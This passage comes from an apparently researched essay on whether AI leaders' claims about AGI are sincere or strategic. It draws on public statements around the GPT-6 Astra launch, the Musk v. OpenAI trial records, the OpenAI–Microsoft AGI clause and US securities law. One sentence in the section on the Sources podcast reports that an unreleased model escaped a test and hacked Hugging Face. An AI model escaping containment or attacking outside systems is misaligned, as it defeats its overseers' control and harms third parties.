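A stronger objection is that the accusation assumes AGI isn't coming. If AGI is close, working on it and guarding against it are among today's problems, and spending money and attention on them is reasonable. In 2025 Bender and Hanna treated it as a mistake to think that a program good at predicting words could do important economic work or science on its own. Models such as Astra have made that premise much weaker. Schmidt's argument is bad either way, because he would accept definite emissions in return for a remedy that may never come.

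### New words for the goal

For a while nearly every leader used the term "AGI" or something close to it, but by August 2025 it had fallen out of fashion. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of sales had named her team "AGI Sherpas" and that Elon Musk had founded xAI to build AGI. Demis Hassabis had told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg had committed Meta to "building full general intelligence".

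Amodei stopped using the term "AGI" before the others. In his 2024 essay, he calls it imprecise, says it has "gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". Zuckerberg switched to "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, and Microsoft adopted "humanist superintelligence" that November. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said this was because rapid progress had made the concept harder to define, according to a report that Newsio (2025) reprinted.

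That explanation fits Amodei's choice of term better than Altman's. Amodei described his new term, "powerful AI", fairly exactly. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Outsiders can test much of that, so he has more to lose if he is wrong. Altman moved to terms no clearer than the one he had complained about. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he treated "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" as one aim. By July 2026 he was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

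Doocs, a technology site summarising a report by The Verge, takes the cynical view that the companies changed their vocabulary and kept their plans. That would help them, because once models can do much of what people used to mean by AGI, a company that names AGI as its goal has to announce success or explain why it hasn't succeeded. Superintelligence is further off, so a company can use it to raise money for longer. But the change of words doesn't show that fundraising is the motive, because a sincere researcher would also name a new goal after nearly reaching the old one.

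Altman has gone back and forth in his statements about AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build it, and in an interview around the same time he called it a "sloppy term", as Marketing AI Institute noted. Later he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

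Altman contradicted himself to the same Forbes reporter within days, and it is hard to see what he gained by it. If his talk were strategic, it should vary with the audience. He may simply be careless with a vague term, although a chief executive whose remarks make headlines has less excuse for that than most people.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On Tuesday 1 September 2026, the date given in its *Trailer*, a new podcast called Sources released a long interview with Altman, much of it about safety. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* says that he explained why OpenAI had slowed some of its research after an unreleased model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

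He called AGI at best a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", the Australian magazine Information Age reported. But he also said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it wouldn't matter. He added that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI.

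OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, on Thursday 3 September. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, told reporters at a briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, since OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their AGI clause in April, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". These remarks come from The New Stack's report, which *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes at length.

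Brockman also said he would leave it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, and added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Fried describes this as Brockman's personal belief. Brockman then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI had made no formal declaration, but Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company thought Astra probably marked the start of AGI.

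### Contradiction, confusion or publicity

Altman and Brockman contradicted each other less than the headlines suggested. Both thought that current models were at or near AGI and that the term was fuzzy, but they disagreed about whether this deserved an announcement. Altman was wrong about how OpenAI's people talk, because Brockman, its president, spent part of the company's biggest launch of the year on the question Altman had just dismissed.

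Altman and Brockman may also have meant different things. Altman was talking about a threshold that a company announces, and Brockman about a mission. The reporters at the launch applied different standards too. Franzen cited the Charter's economic definition, while Constantin cited OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to both in Information Age. The economic definition depends on what a society chooses to pay for, and the looser one doesn't specify which humans, or what the system must be smarter at. Brockman didn't choose between them. He left the verdict to his listeners, so nobody could prove his claim false, and he risked little by making it.

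The third possibility is launch publicity for a model with real advances. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. According to Franzen, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on a set of computer tasks, up from its predecessor's 65.7%. It took about 40 minutes per computer task, down from 75. It also scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, but OpenAI ran that test with its own supporting software, which makes comparisons with other models uncertain. These results are impressive, but they don't establish that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

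OpenAI had plenty to gain from publicity. Investors valued it at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Siegler pointed out that, with no agreed definition, OpenAI had nothing to lose by using the word in its marketing, though he added that such announcements feed the public backlash against AI.

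Months before the briefing, Brockman had already said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", as Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He also discussed AGI with Thompson (2026) in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese summary of that interview for Wallstreetcn, Brockman said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun.

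So he held much the same view before the launch, though he was vaguer then about which model deserved the credit. At the briefing he said that "it might be about this model" and added a slogan. His belief in AGI is probably sincere, but the launch explains much of the slogan and the emphasis on Astra. A carefully planned campaign seems unlikely, because a competent publicist would not have let the chief executive call the key word irrelevant two days earlier.

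The following Monday, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia sells the kind of chip that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it has invested in OpenAI. It gains if other companies decide they need 100,000 chips of their own. It also has reason to flatter OpenAI, a customer that is designing its own chip. Huang would probably have praised Astra whether or not he thought it was AGI, so his post is almost worthless as evidence.

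Brockman had boasted about Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 test, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, is a more reliable source. The foundation would have attracted enormous attention by announcing that its test had detected AGI. Instead, after testing Astra, it said that the model was meaningful progress towards generalisation, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

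## Private records: what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

If leaders' talk about AGI is purely strategic, they probably say something different in private, but outsiders can rarely check. OpenAI is an exception because a long quarrel among its founders has made many of their early emails, texts and private notes public.

### How the records came out

Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in February 2018, first sued the company in February 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. In March OpenAI (2024) replied with a post that quoted a few old emails, and that December OpenAI (2024) released a much longer set. Musk's lawyers included others in their court filings, and extracts from Brockman's journal became public in January 2026. The trial that spring lasted three weeks and produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia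 Inquirer (2026).

Nearly all the revealing documents date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit with nothing to sell, so they are weak evidence about what its leaders want now. The two sides in the lawsuit chose most of what the public has seen. Because they wanted opposite things, both flattering and damaging material came out, but neither had much reason to publish anything that embarrassed both sides.

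Some of these records were more private than others. Many of the emails went to Musk, then one of OpenAI's largest donors, so a message to him about AGI could itself be a pitch for money. Brockman's journal is better evidence of what he believed, because he had nobody else to persuade in it.

### 2015 and 2016: Google, talent and a billion dollars

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. The email is evidence of at least two motives, a belief that powerful AI was coming and a wish to beat Google to it. But the argument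 is convenient, because anyone who wants to build something dangerous can say that someone worse will build it otherwise.

A month later, Altman described the mission in an email as "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", and called safety "a first-class requirement". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) lists the email among the trial exhibits. Altman also wrote that he wanted to hold back a letter about AI regulation until the laboratory was under way, then release it with a line about how starting the laboratory had made him think about what limits the world needed. He may well have wanted regulation, but he planned to time his public concern to suit the launch.

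That November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and proposed $1 billion. "This is real," he added, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The announcement said that donors had "committed $1 billion". In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) put the donations that arrived between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the announced sum. Musk gave roughly $38 million. He chose the $1 billion figure for prestige, though he may have meant his promise when he made it, since he stopped his quarterly payments only after the founders fell out in 2017.

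Brockman made a smaller promise of the same kind. He emailed Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, to ask for a donation, and wrote that he was personally giving $100,000. He never gave the money, as The Verge reported from the trial in *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026).

The founders used OpenAI's mission to recruit people and were fairly open about it. On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the launch announcement's opening and explained that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In the draft, he admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal would matter more to the best researchers.

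The researchers' decisions to join OpenAI are also evidence, though more of their own motives than of those of the people who hired them. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, so OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch. Some of them could still have earned far more elsewhere. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that one had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, made up part of the difference. Even so, someone who cared nothing for the mission would probably have gone to Facebook, so joining OpenAI was a fairly good costly signal.

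In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". When OpenAI used this email against Musk in March 2024, the main text of its post quoted the part about not sharing the science but left out the part about recruitment that immediately followed.

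### 2017: who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, which donors were unlikely to provide. Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. That July, Brockman planned to run a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and later a "government project", for which he wrote two question marks in place of a date.

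The founders could not agree on who would be in charge. Musk wanted to be chief executive and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". One proposal gave him 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI, when the point of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?"

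Altman replied in the thread the next morning with one line, saying he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He told Musk's aide Shivon Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and found their messages childish at times. His reaction doesn't show whether he was sincere, since plenty of sincere people would resent the question. But they had worked with him for nearly two years and still couldn't tell what he wanted, so an outsider who claims to know from his interviews is probably overconfident.

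They also criticised themselves for letting "the idea of financial return" two or three years away drive their decisions. This had made them too relaxed about Musk's control, because they thought their own shares were good enough. They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI", which implies that they thought they might build it.

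Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman gave less noble reasons for the same decision in his journal that September. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the passages. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

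So Brockman had reason to refuse Musk both for humanity's sake and for his own. The email to Musk described the fear of a dictatorship at length and admitted some interest in money, but it also said that he and Sutskever would happily give up their equity to work with Musk. The journal makes that offer hard to take at face value, though it doesn't show that the fear was fake. Both reasons favoured refusing, so his refusal doesn't show which one mattered more to him.

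In November 2017 the founders were still arguing about whether to form a B-corp, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him. He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him", even "morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

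Before the trial, Greg Brockman said under oath that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive but that it "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). At the trial he said his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports his testimony that his financial interests still came second to the mission. Testifying under oath adds little weight to that claim, because nobody could disprove it.

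### The defendants' account

OpenAI accepts that the journal is real but says Musk's lawyers quoted it misleadingly, and it published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to OpenAI, Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then start a for-profit anyway, so they never accepted. On this account, the line about a lie was Brockman's reason for not making the commitment.

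The longer extracts support this reading. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman drafts an alternative message to Musk, saying that they have concerns and want to see how fundraising goes. The "morally bankrupt" line follows a friendly meeting in which Musk had encouraged them to try, and Brockman seems to be talking himself out of something. Elsewhere in the entry, he notes that Sutskever feels they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

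OpenAI also showed that Musk's side had quoted selectively. According to Musk's filing, he insisted that any new entity remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of that call, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). He added, "Must tell the story and not lose moral high ground." Musk registered such a company the same month.

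OpenAI's defence is weaker on Brockman's admission that Musk could correctly call them dishonest. OpenAI says that nobody lied and that Musk and his staff knew what the pair preferred. But according to the judge's order, Brockman had told Musk through Zilis in September that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* also pointed out that OpenAI's rebuttal doesn't address the entry about making $1 billion.

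OpenAI says Musk, who now owns the rival laboratory xAI, sued out of jealousy, regret at having left and a desire to hobble a competitor. Even if all of that is true, his documents are no less genuine.

### What the court decided

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's main claims without a trial. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, as saying the ruling confirmed that there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances. He overstated the ruling. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, so she had found only that a jury might agree with Musk's reading of it.

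On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and threw the case out, Michigan Public (2026) reported. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) quotes the official statement, which covers two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission or what their motives were. The verdict also didn't cover Musk's earlier fraud claims, including ordinary fraud, the claim that would have required proof of an intent to deceive.

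The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman and Brockman acted out of greed. At most it implies that Musk knew enough, or should have known enough, to sue years earlier. That fits OpenAI's claim that its plans were no secret, but Musk could have known about the plans without knowing the reasons for them. He has said he will appeal.

### Public and private versions side by side

| Subject | In public | In private |
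|---|---|---|
| Goal | The 2015 certificate of incorporation: to fund work on "artificial intelligence" | June 2015: to create "the first general AI" |
| Rivals | Altman's draft for the launch: AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" | May 2015: someone other than Google should get there first |
| Funding | Donors had "committed $1 billion" | $100 million would sound hopeless |
| Openness | Brockman's planned answer to Wired magazine in 2016: giving research away is best for the world in the short term | January 2016: sharing everything helps with recruitment |
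| Nonprofit status | Altman's draft for the launch: with no financial obligations, OpenAI can focus on "positive human impact" | January 2018: "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground" |
| For-profit arm | March 2019: it will help to raise capital while still serving the mission | 2017: the same need for capital, along with Brockman's hopes of $1 billion |

The founders told each other that general AI was their goal before they wrote it into OpenAI's legal papers. The certificate of incorporation did not mention AGI until OpenAI amended it in April 2020. (Field's list of exhibits attributes the AGI wording to the 2015 certificate, but the judge and OpenAI's lawyers both quote that certificate without it.) If AGI had been a slogan for outsiders, the founders should have stressed the ambition more in public than in private. But in 2015 people who used the term still lost respect among academics,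 so the founders had some reason to be quiet about it.

The public versions mostly gave true reasons and left out others. Brockman told Musk he would warn Wired that OpenAI might one day hold back dangerous technology. He was therefore willing to disclose the planned retreat from openness, but he hid, or at least didn't mention, that openness helped with hiring. Similarly, in the January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that to keep the moral high ground they must try to remain a nonprofit, work harder on safety and "be perceived" as a place that serves the research community. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which suggests he wasn't only concerned with public relations. He seems to have valued the nonprofit both for its own sake and for how it looked.

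A sincere believer in AGI would also want good staff, prestige and a lead over Google. Personal wealth is harder to explain this way, because building AGI did not require Brockman to have a billion dollars. Wealth is also the motive that the public versions left out most completely.

### Did the founders expect AGI?

OpenAI's founders wrote to each other as if they took AGI seriously. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He also thought that getting machines to form concepts, one of the main unsolved problems, didn't "sound super hard". Sutskever replied with a list of other problems that would remain, and told him that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. This disagreement suggests that Sutskever was sincere, since someone who only wanted to please a rich donor would have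 agreed with Musk.

By July 2017 Sutskever was more optimistic. He told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years computers might be fast enough for an overnight experiment to give them "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if they had the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. This email is weaker evidence of what he believed, because he also asked for more than eight times as many chips and warned that they would need a lot of capital. But he again admitted that key ideas were missing, which wouldn't have helped him argue for more spending.

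The clearest link between AGI forecasts and money is in Brockman's email of January 2018. Reporting on talks he and Sutskever had held with possible backers, Brockman wrote that the two could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He said those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Brockman was privately describing an AGI forecast as something that brings in money, as critics of AGI talk suspect, but he gave no hint that he thought the forecast was false.

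Three months later Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, OpenAI's software was improving so fast at the video game Dota that people inside the company worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Musk had left the board by then, though he was still paying OpenAI's rent, so Altman had less to gain from impressing him. The account is second-hand, but worry among staff is hard to explain if AGI was only a story for investors.

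In his journal, Brockman applied a version of the costly-signal test to Musk. In notes on a conversation with Zilis, he recorded that Musk wouldn't risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", he wrote, "then why not?" That is a good question, but someone can believe in AGI and still doubt that OpenAI will build it. Musk did doubt it in December 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google at 0% without a dramatic change.

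These records count heavily against the idea that OpenAI's founders invented their interest in AGI to raise money. They already believed in AGI in 2015 and 2016, when nobody owned shares in OpenAI, so a stake in the company can't have caused that belief. Few of the published documents are recent enough to show whether the belief changed once some founders had billions of dollars at stake.

### Fragments from other companies

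No collection this large seems to be public for DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic or xAI. The lawsuit did release texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The OpenAI founders' emails discuss DeepMind, but mainly from a rival's point of view. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, describe DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as someone Musk and other OpenAI leaders constantly feared. Their fear is good evidence of why they founded a competitor, but almost no evidence of what Hassabis wanted.

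In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". He didn't say whether he believed in AGI. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion the following year.

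Brockman testified that Musk said, when he left OpenAI, that he would work on AGI at Tesla, his car company, and keep it secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it", according to *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026). If so, Musk meant to pursue AGI where talking about it would have hurt him, which suggests a sincere research aim. But Musk was suing Brockman at the time of the testimony. And in March 2018, a month after Musk resigned, Zilis told him that staff were drafting a public announcement about Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab", and that the messaging was "tricky".

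## Contracts and securities filings: what happens when AGI has a price

Contracts and securities filings are a useful check on what leaders say about AGI elsewhere, because wording in them has consequences that it doesn't have in an essay. In a contract, the term AGI can decide who gets paid, and a false statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit. The best-known example is the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which lasted nearly seven years.

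### The AGI clause, version by version

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, expected AGI to reach world-class expertise in more subjects than any person could, and compared it to a tool with "the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". He told Fortune (2019) that the licensing was meant to pay for building AGI. The 36-page contract became public at the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter.

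OpenAI kept AGI out of its deal with Microsoft. According to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 court documents, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Anyone who expected AGI would have wanted this protection, because AGI would be the most valuable thing the company could make. If OpenAI accepted less money to get the protection, that would be good evidence that it expected AGI, but it isn't clear what OpenAI gave up.

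Microsoft may have given up very little by signing away its rights to AGI, since a firm that thinks AGI is remote expects little from those rights. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues in 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott wanted the 2019 deal because he was worried about Google's lead. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Microsoft to make money mainly by selling computing power to OpenAI. All three wrote this in internal emails. Since Microsoft had other reasons to sign, its signature is poor evidence that it believed in AGI.

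The two companies signed a new agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that under this agreement OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the older definition. A system could therefore outperform people at nearly all paid work and still not count as AGI until it could generate that much profit.

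The profit test makes sense as a repayment term, though it is absurd as a theory of intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on about $13 billion of investment. Under the profit test, OpenAI would not have reached AGI until roughly when it could pay Microsoft the return Microsoft hoped for. OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit before 2029. How much Microsoft stood to lose is less certain, because a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

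In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. The October agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration and let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

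On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They removed the AGI clause two months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a programmer who tracked the clause through OpenAI's posts, took that phrase to mean the clause no longer applied.

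| Version | Who gained if OpenAI declared AGI | Who gained if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI, whose board could end Microsoft's rights to later models | Microsoft, which kept its licence |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, but only once its systems could earn about $100 billion for early investors | Microsoft, probably for many years |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if the panel agreed: its revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end | Microsoft, which kept the payments and the exclusive rights |
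| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
| April 2026 | Neither | Neither |

The April deal had little to do with AGI. Its immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI got the freedom to use any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models. In Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, Alex Heath concluded that access to other clouds was clearly worth more to OpenAI than "whatever AGI meant".

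OpenAI did, though, give up its right under the October terms to stop paying Microsoft as soon as the panel verified AGI. Its leaders would have been reluctant to trade that away if they had expected to convince the panel within months. The trade is some evidence that in April they did not expect to, but they may simply have needed the other clouds more. They may also have wanted to avoid a fight over the panel, which Heath thought looked likely to lead to "a nasty lawsuit".

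### Did OpenAI wait for the clause to end?

On 3 September 2026, about four months after OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause, Brockman told reporters that AGI had arrived. A suspicious reader might infer that the contract had kept him from saying so earlier, especially since he brought up the contract himself at the briefing.

The problem with this inference is that the clause rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI. If Brockman had cared only about money, the best time to announce AGI would have been between October 2025 and April 2026, when a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. He announced it later, when a declaration no longer had any financial value under that contract.

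The clause could still have made people at OpenAI careful about casual remarks. While it was in force, a loose comment from the company's president might have alarmed Microsoft or become evidence in a dispute over whether OpenAI had AGI. After the clause ended in April, he could say "welcome to the AGI era" without the risk of a panel review or legal dispute, so his September remark is less informative than the same words would have been in March.

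The weeks after the clause ended are a partial test of whether it had discouraged OpenAI from declaring AGI. The Musk trial began as the companies announced the new terms. Brockman testified that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. He said the models were capable but "not fully connected to the world". If the clause had been his only reason not to declare AGI, he could have done so then. But as a defendant under oath, he had other reasons for caution.

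The simpler explanation is that Astra was a much better model. It was the first that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests after seeing that the model might reach that level. The delay is better evidence of a real advance than a benchmark score, because it kept the product off the market. Astra also worked directly inside other software, which was roughly the ability Brockman had said at the trial was missing.

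Jensen Huang is a useful comparison because he was not a party to the clause. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he declared in March 2026 that AGI "has already been achieved". That was more than five months before Astra, so a chief executive evidently doesn't need a new model or a change of contract to make the claim. That someone free of the clause spoke first slightly supports the suspicious reading, but Huang gains from AGI talk whatever the state of the technology.

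Astra's abilities probably explain why Brockman spoke in September instead of May, and the end of the clause may explain why he was so relaxed about it. The dates alone can't separate the two explanations, because models keep improving and any declaration was therefore likely to come late, after the clause ended on 27 April 2026. Internal messages in which lawyers told staff to avoid the term before April would be much stronger evidence that the clause mattered.

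AGI may still matter in OpenAI's other contracts. Part of Amazon's investment in the company's $110 billion funding round may depend on a condition, possibly AGI, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If the condition is AGI, OpenAI had a financial reason to encourage the idea that AGI had arrived, though a remark that lets listeners decide whether it has would be unlikely to satisfy a contract.

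Others at OpenAI described the model more soberly. Five days after the launch, Sarah Friar, the finance chief, called Astra "a major step forward in AI capability" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). Finance chiefs tend to be careful about claims that investors will read, for good legal reasons.

### Optimism and fraud in securities law

US law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts call a statement puffery if it is too vague to meet that standard. For example, a chief executive who says that the firm has a brilliant future is puffing, but one who says that it has 10 million customers when it has 2 million has misstated a material fact.

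Forecasts and opinions fall somewhere between the two. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not for forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that undermine it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, applied these rules to AI washing in a case against Presto Automation. Presto sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Presto agreed to cease and desist from further violations, but the SEC did not fine the company, partly because its finances were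 poor.

Private companies aren't exempt either. That April, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

Investigators could check both claims by counting. If Presto had called its product "an important step towards AGI", the SEC would have had nothing to count, and the claim would almost certainly have been puffery. The same goes for a company's statement that its mission is to build AGI. A promise of AGI within three years is a forecast, and Brockman's "I think we're there" is an opinion about an undefined term. To show that he misled anyone, a plaintiff would probably have to prove that he didn't believe his own statement or was hiding contrary test results.

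Fraud law therefore does little to limit talk about AGI, although it does limit the specific claims around it, such as how much of a job a model can do without help. The October 2025 agreement briefly made claims about AGI specific too. If OpenAI had told investors that the panel had verified AGI, the investors could have checked whether the panel had met and what it decided, and billions of dollars would have depended on the answer. Once the clause was gone, "we have AGI" was again hard to prove or disprove.

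### AGI in company filings

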